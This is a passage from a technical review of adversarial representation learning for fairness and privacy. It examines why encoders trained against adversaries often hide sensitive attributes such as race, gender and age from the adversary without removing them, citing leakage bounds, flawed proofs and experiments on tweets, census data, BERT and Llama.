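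| Encoder updates | q, optimal adversary | Leakage (bits) | q, one adversary step per update | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.0004 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With single steps, the leakage almost vanishes after two updates. But the adversary still assigns an 80% probability to a match, so the encoder keeps reducing matches until the bit never matches S and therefore reveals everyone's group. The surrogate is then −1.1 bits, its lowest value so far, so an owner who keeps the encoder from which the adversary predicted S worst would publish this version.

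Sadeghi and colleagues remove the lag by using kernel ridge regression as the adversary. This is a linear regression on nonlinear features of Z with a penalty on large weights. A formula gives its optimum for each batch of data, and the encoder's gradient passes through that formula. They also prove a modest advantage for exact solutions. An encoder trained with an inexact task classifier and adversary can't beat one trained with exact solutions on both task performance and leakage, when the best possible classifier and adversary are used to measure them.

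A test of the exact method used the German credit data, which has 1,000 records, with age as the sensitive attribute. After each encoder was frozen, a new classifier was trained to recover the age group. Its median accuracy over five runs was 87.1% for ordinary adversarial training, about the same as on the raw data, and 80.1% for the exact method. Always guessing the majority group gives 81%. The two methods differ in the adversary's model family as well as in how it is trained, so exactness may not explain the whole improvement. The exact method's adversary is also a regression that minimises squared error, so even its exact optimum is not the mutual information I(Z;S).

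### Enough fresh data

The leakage that matters is small compared with the noise in a measured log-loss. The leakage limit for ruling out a parity gap of 0.1 is about 0.007 bits, which is how much information a single bit carries about S if it matches S for 55% of people. The best forecaster of S from that bit has a loss of 0.86 bits when it is right and 1.15 bits when it is wrong, so the loss has a standard deviation of 0.14 bits per person. On 1,000 held-out people, the average loss has a standard error of 0.0046 bits, more than half the leakage in question. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 bits takes about 21,000 people.

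This calculation assumes that the adversary already makes the best possible forecast, but in practice it has to learn to forecast from data. If it memorises individuals in that data instead, the encoder is trained to remove leakage that doesn't exist, and the adversary can miss real leakage on new people.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) gives a condition under which a finite sample suffices, stated for the parity gap instead of bits. The paper calls a rule that learns from labelled records to predict S from Z an auditor. Its theorem says that some auditor's parity gap differs from the largest possible one, on average, by at most

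2 · Σ_s √( I_χ²(X;Z|S=s) / n_s )

where n_s is the number of records from group s. I_χ² is the chi-squared mutual information, which replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with an average squared relative difference. It concerns X and Z, so it measures how precisely the representation pins down the original record.

If Z takes k values, this quantity is at most k − 1. With 10,000 records per group, the bound is 0.04 for two values and 0.16 for seventeen. Most adversarial encoders, however, compute Z as a continuous vector without adding noise, in which case the quantity is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

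### Training that settles

The one-bit game's only fixed point is q = r = 1/2. Near that point, each simultaneous update with learning rate μ multiplies the size of the oscillations by about √(1 − μ/4 + μ²). At a learning rate of 0.1 the oscillations shrink by less than 1% per update, and above 0.25 they grow. The leakage of the published encoder then depends on when the owner stops training.

Larger games have the same problem. Sadeghi and colleagues describe strong rotation around fixed points, which requires very small learning rates, and warn that training can also settle at points that do not solve the game. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient descent in the original domain-adaptation setting can violate the conditions that guarantee convergence. It replaces gradient descent with Runge-Kutta methods, which evaluate the gradient at several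 trial points before each step. This improved transfer performance by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations. These methods make optimisation steadier, but they do not fix an adversary's inability to represent the posterior.

In an earlier paper, *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) study a game in which the encoder, task classifier and adversary are all linear and the loss is squared error. The game is non-convex, but they derive a formula for its global optimum, so they don't need to iterate. They call the same calculation "analytically infeasible" for deep networks. The linear solution meets the premises about optimality and settling completely, but its linear adversary still can't detect an xor pattern.

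### How much leakage a small gap permits

An adversary need not be perfect if the gap is small at every encoder within reach. Suppose that it never exceeds e. Let f be the encoder with the lowest surrogate and f* the encoder with the lowest mutual information. Writing I and J as functions of the encoder,

I(f) = J(f) + gap(f) ≤ J(f) + e ≤ J(f*) + e ≤ I(f*) + e

The first inequality is the assumption about the gap. The second holds because f minimises the surrogate, and the third because the surrogate never exceeds the mutual information. The leakage of f is therefore within e of the minimum.

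If sampling also shifts the surrogate by up to η, the excess leakage can reach e + 2η, and if training then stops δ above the lowest surrogate value, it can reach e + 2η + δ. With a task loss in the objective, L_task + λ·I(Z;S) is within λe of its minimum by the same argument. Leakage alone can then exceed its minimum by more than e if the encoder gains task accuracy in return.

The proof uses the size of the gap only at f, the encoder that training selects, so a small gap at some other encoder isn't enough. In the xor example, an owner who tested the logistic adversary on the encoder that outputs (A, S), or on the one that replaces S with a new coin toss, would find no gap. Training can still select the encoder that outputs (A, A xor S), where the gap is 1 bit. The owner needs a bound that covers every encoder training can reach, because training favours encoders with a low surrogate and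 a wide gap lowers the surrogate. Testing f afterwards with a stronger attacker can reveal a gap but can't give an upper bound on it.

The bound also has to be tight. If e is 0.05 bits and the minimum leakage is zero, the selected representation may still permit a parity gap of 0.26.

### Settings that satisfy the premises

If Z takes only a few values, the adversary can be a lookup table that stores, for each value, the share of people in each group. Counting the records gives the optimal table for the sample, so the only error is sampling error. With two groups, k values and n records, counting overstates the mutual information by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats. With 10,000 records, that is about 0.001 bits for 16 values and 0.07 bits for 1,000 values. But anyone who can fill in the table can also calculate I(Z;S) directly from the same counts, so they don't need the adversary.

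With continuous data, the standard favourable case is two groups with Gaussian distributions and the same covariance matrix Σ. Let their means be m₀ and m₁. In the ratio of the two densities the quadratic terms in z cancel, which leaves

log [p(S=1|z) / p(S=0|z)] = (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z + constant

When the two groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds of group membership are linear in the representation, so a logistic regression adversary can represent them exactly. Its log-loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent finds the optimum. A linear encoder, with or without added Gaussian noise, keeps the groups Gaussian with a shared covariance, so logistic regression can represent the log-odds exactly for every such encoder.

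A neural encoder does not preserve that form. Suppose its output z is normally distributed with mean zero in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. By symmetry, the best logistic regression predicts the overall group shares for everyone, so it detects no leakage. Yet a lender who approves everyone with z between −1.57 and 1.57 would produce a parity gap of 0.48.

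Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, tested adversarial training in two such simple settings. In the first, the public and private variables are both binary. In the second, the public variable is Gaussian within each of two private groups. They derived the optimal privacy mechanisms mathematically, trained others against an adversary with log-loss, and found that the trained mechanisms matched the theoretical ones. Adversarial training can therefore find the optimal mechanism when the posterior is simple, but this result does not guarantee that it will do so for learned representations of images, text or long census records.

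### Equilibrium and confident errors

Roy and Boddeti proposed the maximum-entropy variant, which trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uncertain, partly because of what happens away from equilibrium. For a fixed encoder, they minimise the adversary's log-loss at each z, subject to the predicted probabilities summing to one, and obtain the true posterior p(s|z). This assumes that the adversary can output any probability distribution at each z. At that optimum, the standard and maximum-entropy encoders both maximise H(S|Z), so any difference between them must come from an adversary that is not optimal.

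Against such an adversary, the standard encoder's objective rewards confident errors. With two groups, the adversary's loss is 1 bit when it gives each group a probability of 50%, but 6.6 bits when it gives the true group a probability of 1%. The encoder therefore raises the loss most by moving members of each group to where the adversary gives the other group the highest probability. This separates the groups completely, and an attacker can recover S by reversing the adversary's answers.

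An optimal adversary rules this out because its forecasts are calibrated. Among the people to whom it gives a 99% probability of group 1, 99% belong to group 1. Its average log-loss never exceeds H(S), so a held-out loss clearly above H(S) is a sign that the adversary has fallen behind or overfitted, not that protection is unusually good. After substituting the optimal adversary into the standard encoder's objective, Roy and Boddeti still say that the encoder becomes "more certain about the other labels", but the objection no longer applies there.

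Their proof that the maximum-entropy encoder reaches a uniform forecast has a related weakness, because it holds the adversary fixed while the encoder changes. Suppose a frozen logistic adversary uses only the first of two coordinates of Z. The encoder can set that coordinate, for everyone, to the value at which the adversary gives both groups equal probability, and encode S in the second. The forecast is then uniform, but Z still reveals the group. With equal groups, a uniform forecast proves independence only if the adversary is still optimal after the encoder has changed.

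The small game in which the standard method circled shows that the training can be unstable, but it is also limited as evidence about leakage. Every record has the same input, x = 1, so Z is the same for everyone and carries no information about S at any setting of the weights.

### A guarantee that needs the true conditional entropy

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, by Zhao, Chi and colleagues, offers a guarantee against arbitrary attackers. For an attribute with two values, write H* for the conditional entropy H(S|Z) in bits. Their theorem says that any attacker who sees Z, and has no other information about S, guesses wrongly with probability at least

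H* / (2 log₂(6/H*))

The theorem is correct but loose. With two groups of equal size and a Z that is independent of S, H* is 1 bit and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19%, although every attacker is wrong half the time. In the one-bit example it guarantees at least 12%, and the best attacker is wrong 20% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result by which the binary entropy of the error rate is at least H* here, gives the exact error rate in both cases.

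The larger problem is that H* has to be estimated. In their experiments, Zhao, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding it for a deep network, and they substitute the log-loss of the best adversary they trained. No classifier's log-loss is below H*, so this substitute can overestimate H* but not underestimate it. Since the formula increases with H*, the resulting guarantee can be too high as well.

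In the xor example, the logistic adversary has a loss of 1 bit. Substituting this into the formula implies that every attacker errs at least 19% of the time, but the network with two hidden units never errs. The true H* is zero, so the correct minimum error rate is also zero. The calculation is valid only with a lower bound on H(S|Z), but a trained adversary's loss is an upper bound.

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* reports that its guarantees held for all the representation-learning methods tested on Adult and on a set of face images. This is a weak check if the adversary's forecasts are calibrated. Its log-loss then equals the entropy of S given those forecasts, so the theorem gives a valid lower bound on the error of anyone who sees only the forecasts. An attacker no better than the adversary cannot get below that bound, which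 is in doubt only for a better attacker. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer found the bounds far below the observed error rates and suggested a test on synthetic data, which would allow a comparison with the true H*. Another asked what remains guaranteed if training does not reach the optimal adversary.

### A bound inferred from the discriminator's accuracy

Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, diagnose stroke from video and speech, and use adversarial training to hide age, gender and posture. One of their lemmas claims an upper bound on the leakage. If the discriminator (their name for the adversary) has an accuracy of 0.5 + ε and there are G groups, the lemma says that

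I(Z;S) ≤ 2ε² log G + H(S)·(ε + O(ε²))

The proof assumes an optimal discriminator, then reverses two inequalities. The first limits how far accuracy can rise above chance, using a total variation distance. The second, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance using the square root of the mutual information. Together they imply that high accuracy requires high mutual information. For two equal groups and an accuracy ε above chance, the correct result is a lower bound on the leakage, I(Z;S) ≥ 2ε² nats, but the proof concludes that I(Z;S) ≤ 2ε².

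The lemma fails even for an optimal discriminator. If two groups are the same size and Z reveals the group of 1% of people and nothing about the rest, the leakage is 0.01 bits. The best possible accuracy is 50.5%, so ε is 0.005 and the lemma's upper bound is only about 0.005 bits. The correct upper bound for two equal groups is 2ε bits, which this example attains, but it also requires an optimal discriminator. With the xor encoder and the logistic adversary, the accuracy is 50%, so both formulas give a bound of zero, although the actual leakage is 1 bit.

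The training procedure makes an optimal discriminator less likely. For stability, Sha and colleagues give the discriminator a learning rate ten times smaller than the main model's, and their convergence proof assumes that the ratio of the two rates shrinks to zero. The encoder then adapts to a nearly fixed discriminator, but the optimality premise requires the discriminator to adapt faster than the encoder. In the one-bit game, the slower discriminator makes the encoder overshoot further.

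New classifiers, trained for the three attributes after the representation was frozen, provide better evidence than the lemma. All of them scored at chance, compared with an average of 96.1% without adversarial training. But the held-out fifth of the 2,430 simulated subjects contains only 486, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Even if the new classifiers for gender and posture were optimal, their true accuracy could be two standard errors above the measured one, which would be compatible with up to 0.09 bits of leakage. That is more than ten times the limit for ruling out a parity gap of 0.1.

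## Text classifiers whose leakage the adversary missed

In the best-known case of an adversary missing leakage, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained classifiers on tweets against an adversary until the adversary did no better than chance. They then froze the encoders and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary. The attacker predicted the tweet writers' race, gender and age at rates clearly above chance.

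### The Twitter experiment

The race labels came from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Its labels are predictions based on each author's location and word choice, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only those with a confidence above 80%. They used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. They call this an extreme case because the label depends so heavily on language, so the leaked attribute is, strictly speaking, dialect. The gender and age labels came from PAN16, which covers 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators labelled each user's gender and age band by hand, with the help of LinkedIn profiles.

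Each classifier had one of two main tasks. The sentiment task was to predict whether the emojis deleted from a tweet were positive or negative, and the mention task was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets and each development set had 10,000. Both sets were balanced by group and task label, so a random guess at the group would be right half the time, and knowing the task label would not improve the guess.

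The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a tweet word by word, and it represented each tweet as 300 numbers. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units and was connected to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. The attacker was trained on the frozen encoder's output for the same training tweets and tested on the same development tweets.

| Main task, attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
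|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% when the attacker's was 56.0%. With 10,000 development tweets, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so chance does not explain the difference. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%. The adversary's accuracy also stayed within one percentage point of 50% for gender and age, and within about four points for mention detection and race.

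With two groups of equal size, a classifier that guesses group membership correctly with probability a has a parity gap of 2a − 1 when its guesses are used as decisions. An owner who relied on the adversary's 49.0% accuracy would expect a gap of about 0.02. The attacker's results imply gaps of 0.12 on the development tweets, 0.19 on the unseen tweets, and 0.26 for mention detection and race. The attacker's three accuracies imply leakage of at least 0.010, 0.027 and 0.050 bits. All three leakages exceed 0.007 bits, the most that would still rule out a gap of 0.1.

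Adversarial training did remove some information. Measured as accuracy above 50%, race leakage fell by 59% in the sentiment task and 39% in the mention task, but gender leakage fell by only 16% and age leakage by only 22%.

According to an appendix to the paper, a representation with no leakage would guarantee both parity and equalised odds on balanced data. This is true of parity but not of equalised odds. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a classifier approves 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified people in one group, and 60% and 40% in the other. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%, so the decision is independent of the group, but the error rate is 10% in the first group and 40% in the second.

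### What equal architectures rule out

With the attacker's weights, Elazar and Goldberg's adversary would also have scored 56.0% on the final encoder. It could therefore represent a better classifier than the one it learned, so a lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The attacker was trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary was trained on one that kept changing to increase the adversary's error. This violates the premise that the adversary is optimal at every encoder update.

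The attacker may still have lacked the capacity to detect some leakage, since it could have missed the same patterns as the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, different values of the adversary's weight λ, and ensembles of adversaries with different starting weights, while keeping the attacker at 300 units. The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points.

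| Training | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 to 8,000 units | 6.2 to 8.1 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 4.3 to 10.2 |
| λ from 0.5 to 5 | 6.8 to 10.2 | 4.9 to 7.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Two to five adversaries | 4.8 to 7.4 | 4.1 to 6.4 | 5.7 to 8.8 |

No setting worked best in every case. For race, every larger adversary left more leakage than the original one. For age, an adversary with 500 units did well, but one with 5,000 left more leakage than training with no adversary at all. Using five adversaries gave the lowest leakage for race, 54.8%, though accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five epochs. The classifier never learned the main task with ten adversaries, or with λ = 5 on the sentiment task.

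Elazar and Goldberg made two other attempts that test the moving-target explanation more directly. They reset the adversary's weights every few epochs, and in other runs they let it train for some epochs before the encoder began training against it. Neither attempt helped, but neither brings the adversary to its optimum before *every* encoder update, so the failures are only weak evidence against this explanation.

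Leakage was worse when race helped to predict sentiment. When the racial groups were unevenly split between the two sentiments, the attacker scored 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Using a larger adversary raised the attacker's score to between 63.8% and 69.4%, while using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%. The attacker was trained and tested on balanced data, so it could not score well just by detecting sentiment. This fits the earlier argument that an encoder gains more from hiding S than from removing it when S is useful for the main task.

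### Rare words and overfitting

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder and adversary had overfitted, removing the information from the training tweets but leaving it in new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information was still present in tweets that the adversary had trained on.

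Another possibility was that rare words keep their association with one group because the encoder sees them only a few times. To test this, they repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. Words in those tweets were rarer than words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and the difference was highly significant. This result is suggestive, but dialect words may well be rarer than ordinary words regardless of the adversary.

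Another test also suggests that most of the leakage came from how the encoder combined words, rather than from individual words. Elazar and Goldberg built hybrid encoders by combining the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the recurrent network of a better-protected one, and the reverse. The attacker scored 59.3% against the hybrid with the leaky word vectors and 67.8% against the one with the leaky recurrent network.

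Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier trained to detect an attribute is likely to use other, correlated features as well, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. An encoder trained against such a classifier may then remove the wrong features. Their experiments on synthetic data, sentence pairs and tweets agree with the proof.

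### Whether the leakage carries over to new people

A year later, Elazar co-authored *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva et al., 2019), which partly challenged his own result. The paper examined whether the attacker had learned anything general about gender and age or only the peculiarities of one sample. This is a reasonable worry about PAN16, which has 436 users and hundreds of tweets from each. A random split can put the same person's tweets on both sides, and an attacker can then score better by recognising the person.

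They repeated the mention-detection experiment, setting aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the same attackers, without retraining, to other collections. Each table cell gives the attacker's accuracy without and with adversarial training of the encoder.

| Test data | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| PAN16, new authors | 67.9%, 53.5% | 56.8%, 53.7% |
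| 100 other Twitter authors | not tested | 50.9%, 52.6% |
| Crowdsourced Twitter labels | not tested | 51.6%, 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6%, 55.1% | 50.9%, 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0%, 50.3% | 50.4%, 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3%, 50.2% | 50.3%, 48.3% |

Outside PAN16, most results are close to chance, including those for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 participants ten of the tweets that the attackers had classified most confidently, and the participants could not tell the authors' gender. The researchers conclude that the attackers relied on accidental correlations, which would not bias decisions about new samples.

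The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. An attacker that fails on blogs after training on tweets has learned a rule that doesn't transfer, but a new attacker trained on labelled blogs might find one that works. Mutual information depends on the population, and the experiment did not measure how much Z reveals about gender among bloggers. Within PAN16, the attackers still did better than chance on new authors after adversarial training, though their accuracy of 53.7% implies a parity gap of only 0.07.

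None of this conflicts with the 59.7% figure, which is for race in the sentiment task, on unseen tweets from DIAL. Barrett and colleagues tested gender and age in the mention task and used neither DIAL nor race labels. Many authors are also more likely to share a dialect than the quirks of 436 users. The 59.7% is still limited, because the unseen tweets came from the same corpus and were labelled by the same model. Barrett and colleagues call their findings "orthogonal" to the earlier paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove the information. Their reply does make the original figures for gender (58.5%) and age (57.3%) less reliable as estimates for people outside the sample.

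### The Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, tried to improve the adversarial design and replaced the LSTM with BERT, a much larger pretrained language model. A small network called the scrubber sits between BERT and the two classifiers, and its output is the representation. The encoder and scrubber are trained to make the adversary's prediction uncertain, much as in Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method. An optional second penalty, the δ-loss, is roughly the probability that the adversary assigns to the true group.

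The paper proves that training ends without leakage under these conditions:

- The adversary's loss is convex and smooth in its weights.
- Some setting of the encoder and scrubber carries no information about S, and the best adversary for it always predicts the larger group.
- Training converges.
- The adversary is strong enough to predict S from the representation as accurately as possible.

The first and last conditions are hard to satisfy together. The paper's adversary is a single-layer network. If that layer is linear, its log-loss is convex, but it can't detect an xor pattern. Adding hidden layers would let it detect the pattern, but the loss would no longer be convex. The proof also assumes convergence, which is itself in doubt.

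The proof also includes the false step that making the adversary's forecast more uncertain always raises its loss. When the adversary is confidently wrong about someone, a more uncertain forecast lowers its loss. The step holds on average for a calibrated adversary, but the proof applies it to every person.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that, with two groups, a scrubber trained with the δ-loss learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, just as an encoder in the one-bit case can fool the adversary by exchanging 0 and 1. A new classifier could still recover S, so they used the δ-loss only on a dataset with three gender labels.

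They evaluated the representations with new classifiers and also with description length, which measures how much effort it takes to extract S. In this measure, a sender and a receiver both have everyone's Z, and the sender has to transmit everyone's S. The sender uses one bit per person for the first 0.1% of labels. Both sides then train a classifier on those labels, and its predictions determine the code for the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far after each block, until every label has been sent. Each label after the first block takes as many bits as the classifier's log-loss on it, so the description length is short if a classifier can learn S accurately from few labels.

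The table gives the results for race on DIAL, with sentiment as the main task. F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing scores 50. I took the code lengths to be in kilobits because that unit fits a training set of 166,000 labels.

| Representation | F1 for race | Code length (kilobits) | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 74.3 | 242.6 | 1.46 |
| BERT fine-tuned without an adversary | 81.7 | 176.2 | 1.06 |
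| Encoder output after adversarial training | 69.7 | 273.0 | 1.65 |
| Scrubber output | 58.2 | 290.6 | 1.75 |

As intended, the code gets longer when F1 falls. But all four codes use more than the 1 bit per label needed to send the labels without a classifier. Even the code for the unprotected representation uses 1.06 bits per label, although a classifier's accuracy of about 81% means that the representation leaks at least 0.3 bits. The classifiers probably overfitted and made overconfident predictions. A long code therefore shows that these particular classifiers performed poorly, and it puts no upper limit on I(Z;S).

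On PAN16, the scrubber lowered F1 for predicting gender from 68.6 to 48.6 and age from 59.0 to 50.5, with almost no loss on mention detection. On DIAL, it lowered race prediction from 31.2 to 8.2 points above chance. This is a larger reduction than Elazar and Goldberg achieved with five adversaries (from 14.5 to 4.8), but more leakage remains because BERT encoded more about race to begin with.

### Later tests with modern language models

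The Scrubber's evaluation used a standard software library's default neural classifier. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested it and four other earlier methods against stronger classifiers. They trained neural networks with three random seeds and tried seven settings for support vector machines, which can draw very irregular boundaries, then kept the highest accuracy. On fine-tuned BERT representations, even after the best earlier method was applied, the classifiers predicted race on DIAL with accuracy 12 to 13 points above always guessing the majority class, and gender on a collection of biographies with accuracy 14 points above it.

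Akbari and colleagues also found that a neural attacker can fail as badly as an adversary. They trained an encoder with four hidden layers to minimise a kernel measure of dependence on S, without an adversary. Their neural attackers scored at chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. After they reduced the number of dimensions in the representation, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine. The original representation had contained information about S in a form that was hard for a neural network to learn from.

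Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, still describe adversarial removal as often incomplete and sometimes unstable, and cite the 2018 experiment. A test on a larger language model had mixed results. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays and used gradient reversal to hide the patient's recorded race. They targeted the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, a vector that a hospital might store or pass on. The five race categories were equally common, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

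Liu and colleagues chose a checkpoint by testing newly trained attackers on validation data, so they did not depend on the adversary's score. At that checkpoint, new linear and neural attackers scored 20.3% and 20.6%. After 800 more training steps they scored 22.7% and 22.8%, about the same as the 23.0% and 21.9% for a model trained without adversarial pressure. The protection was temporary, and this vector had little leakage to remove.

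The average of the vectors for the whole prompt leaked much more. A linear attacker recovered race from it about 32% of the time when the adversary had targeted only the last vector. When Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer adversary on the average, the lowest recovery rate on validation data was 30.8%, compared with 31.6% without adversarial pressure.

For gender, a two-layer adversary on the last vector reduced a linear attacker's accuracy from 76.9% to 70.0%, where chance is 50%. That still permits a parity gap of 0.40. A two-layer network can represent any rule that a linear attacker can, so capacity does not explain this leakage either. The adversary may have lagged behind the encoder, as in the Twitter experiment. But its weight in the objective was only 0.03, so the encoder may also have kept information that the adversary could detect, because removing it would have hurt the main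 task too much to improve the overall objective.

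## Tabular and image encoders that hid information instead of removing it

In the Twitter experiment, attackers trained on a frozen encoder recovered information that the adversary had missed. On the Adult census data, they also needed a routine preprocessing step, rescaling each column. Gupta and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the finished representations of two adversarial methods, and the classifiers succeeded only after this rescaling.

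### Adult before and after scaling

One of the methods was Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy variant, which trains the encoder to make the adversary uncertain. The other was Adversarial Forgetting, a 2020 method by Jaiswal and colleagues in which a second encoder learns a mask that blocks parts of the representation. Both groups had reported near-perfect removal of gender on Adult with almost no loss of task accuracy. Their evidence was that a classifier trained on Z predicted gender poorly.

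Gupta and colleagues trained encoders with eight outputs over a wide range of penalty weights, from 0.1 to 100 for the maximum-entropy method. Their new classifiers had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 50 units. On the raw Z, these classifiers predicted gender no better than always guessing the larger group, which is right about 68% of the time. The researchers then standardised each column of Z by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training set alone. After that, even a model simpler than the adversary could predict gender very easily.

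Standard scaling is reversible, so it can't change I(Z;S). It also doesn't enlarge the set of functions the classifier can represent, because the first layer could do the same subtraction and multiplication itself. The adversary could therefore already represent a good predictor of gender, but training did not find it. Changes in the encoder during training can't fully explain this failure, because the new classifiers also failed on the raw Z of a fixed encoder.

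Many people scale their data before training a classifier, so a vendor with no interest in gender would uncover the hidden gender information by accident. Some of the income classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained on the scaled representations had larger parity gaps than a network trained on the original data without a fairness constraint.

An obvious fix is to build the scaling into the adversary. Gupta and colleagues added batch normalisation, which standardises each column using the mean and variance of the current batch of records, after the adversary's input and after its hidden layer. The results hardly changed. They concluded that adversarial methods may only hide the information from the adversary.

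*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch without any special preprocessing. During training, the adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the attributes. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable signal, though usually less when the adversarial penalty was stronger.

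### How a small scale hides a full bit

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the encoder outputs Z = 0.001·S. Z is 0 for everyone in one group and 0.001 for everyone in the other, so the leakage is 1 bit. The adversary is a logistic regression with a free intercept and a weight that can't exceed 10.

1. The two groups' scores can differ by at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.
2. The best intercept centres them on zero, at −0.005 and +0.005.
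3. The adversary then gives each person's true group a probability of 50.1%.
4. Its log-loss is log(1 + e^(−0.005)), which is 0.0025 nats below the loss of a coin toss. The surrogate is therefore about 0.004 bits.

The table compares this encoder with some alternatives, always against the best adversary with a weight of at most 10.

| Representation | Leakage (bits) | Surrogate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
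| S | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1·S | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.001·S | 1 | 0.004 |
| 0.001·S after standard scaling | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001·S plus Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Shrinking the encoder's output a thousandfold reduces the surrogate almost to zero without removing any of the leakage. The maximum-entropy penalty rewards this even more, falling to about 0.000005 bits in this example, because forecasts of 50.1% are almost as uncertain as possible.

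If the groups were equal in size, the adversary's accuracy would still reveal that the encoder had hidden group information, since a forecast that gives each person's true group a 50.1% chance is correct for everyone. With a 68/32 split, accuracy would not reveal this, because the best intercept puts every forecast near 68% for the larger group. The adversary then assigns everyone to that group, and its accuracy equals the majority baseline. Gupta and colleagues saw this kind of failure on the raw Z.

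Limited training has a similar effect to a cap of 10, although nobody imposes that exact cap in practice. The gradient for the adversary's weight is proportional to Z. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 0.000025 per step, so it needs 400,000 steps to reach 10. Adam, the optimiser that Gupta and colleagues used for their encoders and adversaries, adapts its steps to the size of the gradient. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the weight would reach 10 after roughly 10,000 steps. However, a surrogate of 0.99 bits requires a weight of 10,000, which would take about 10 million steps.

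This may also be why batch normalisation didn't help. These layers add a small constant, commonly 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The column 0.001·S has a variance of 0.00000025, so the layer brings it to only about 16% of the normal scale, and the encoder can shrink the column further. But this is a guess about Gupta and colleagues' encoders, which may have used some other pattern as well.

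Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the encoder reduces the leakage itself, because the two groups' distributions then overlap almost completely. With means only 0.001 apart, the mutual information is about (0.001/0.1)²/8, or 0.00001 nats, and no rule that uses Z can have a parity gap above 0.004. Rescaling can't undo this because it magnifies the noise along with the signal. The adversary's cap also stops mattering, because the true posterior is now a logistic function with a weight of only 0.1.

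### An image encoder that defeated one of two identical classifiers

Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019), in *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, encountered the problem while trying to redraw one person in another person's pose. They trained one encoder to produce a pose code and another to produce an appearance code, and a decoder combined the two into a picture. The pose code should contain no information about appearance, so it corresponds to Z and the appearance code corresponds to S.

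Their adversary, T, receives a pose code and an appearance code and classifies them as a genuine or random pair. If T were optimal, its average output on genuine pairs would equal the mutual information between the codes. The researchers set a limit of 0.125 nats and used T's gradients to train the pose encoder. They also trained a second classifier, T′, with the same architecture and objective, but did not use its gradients to train the encoder.

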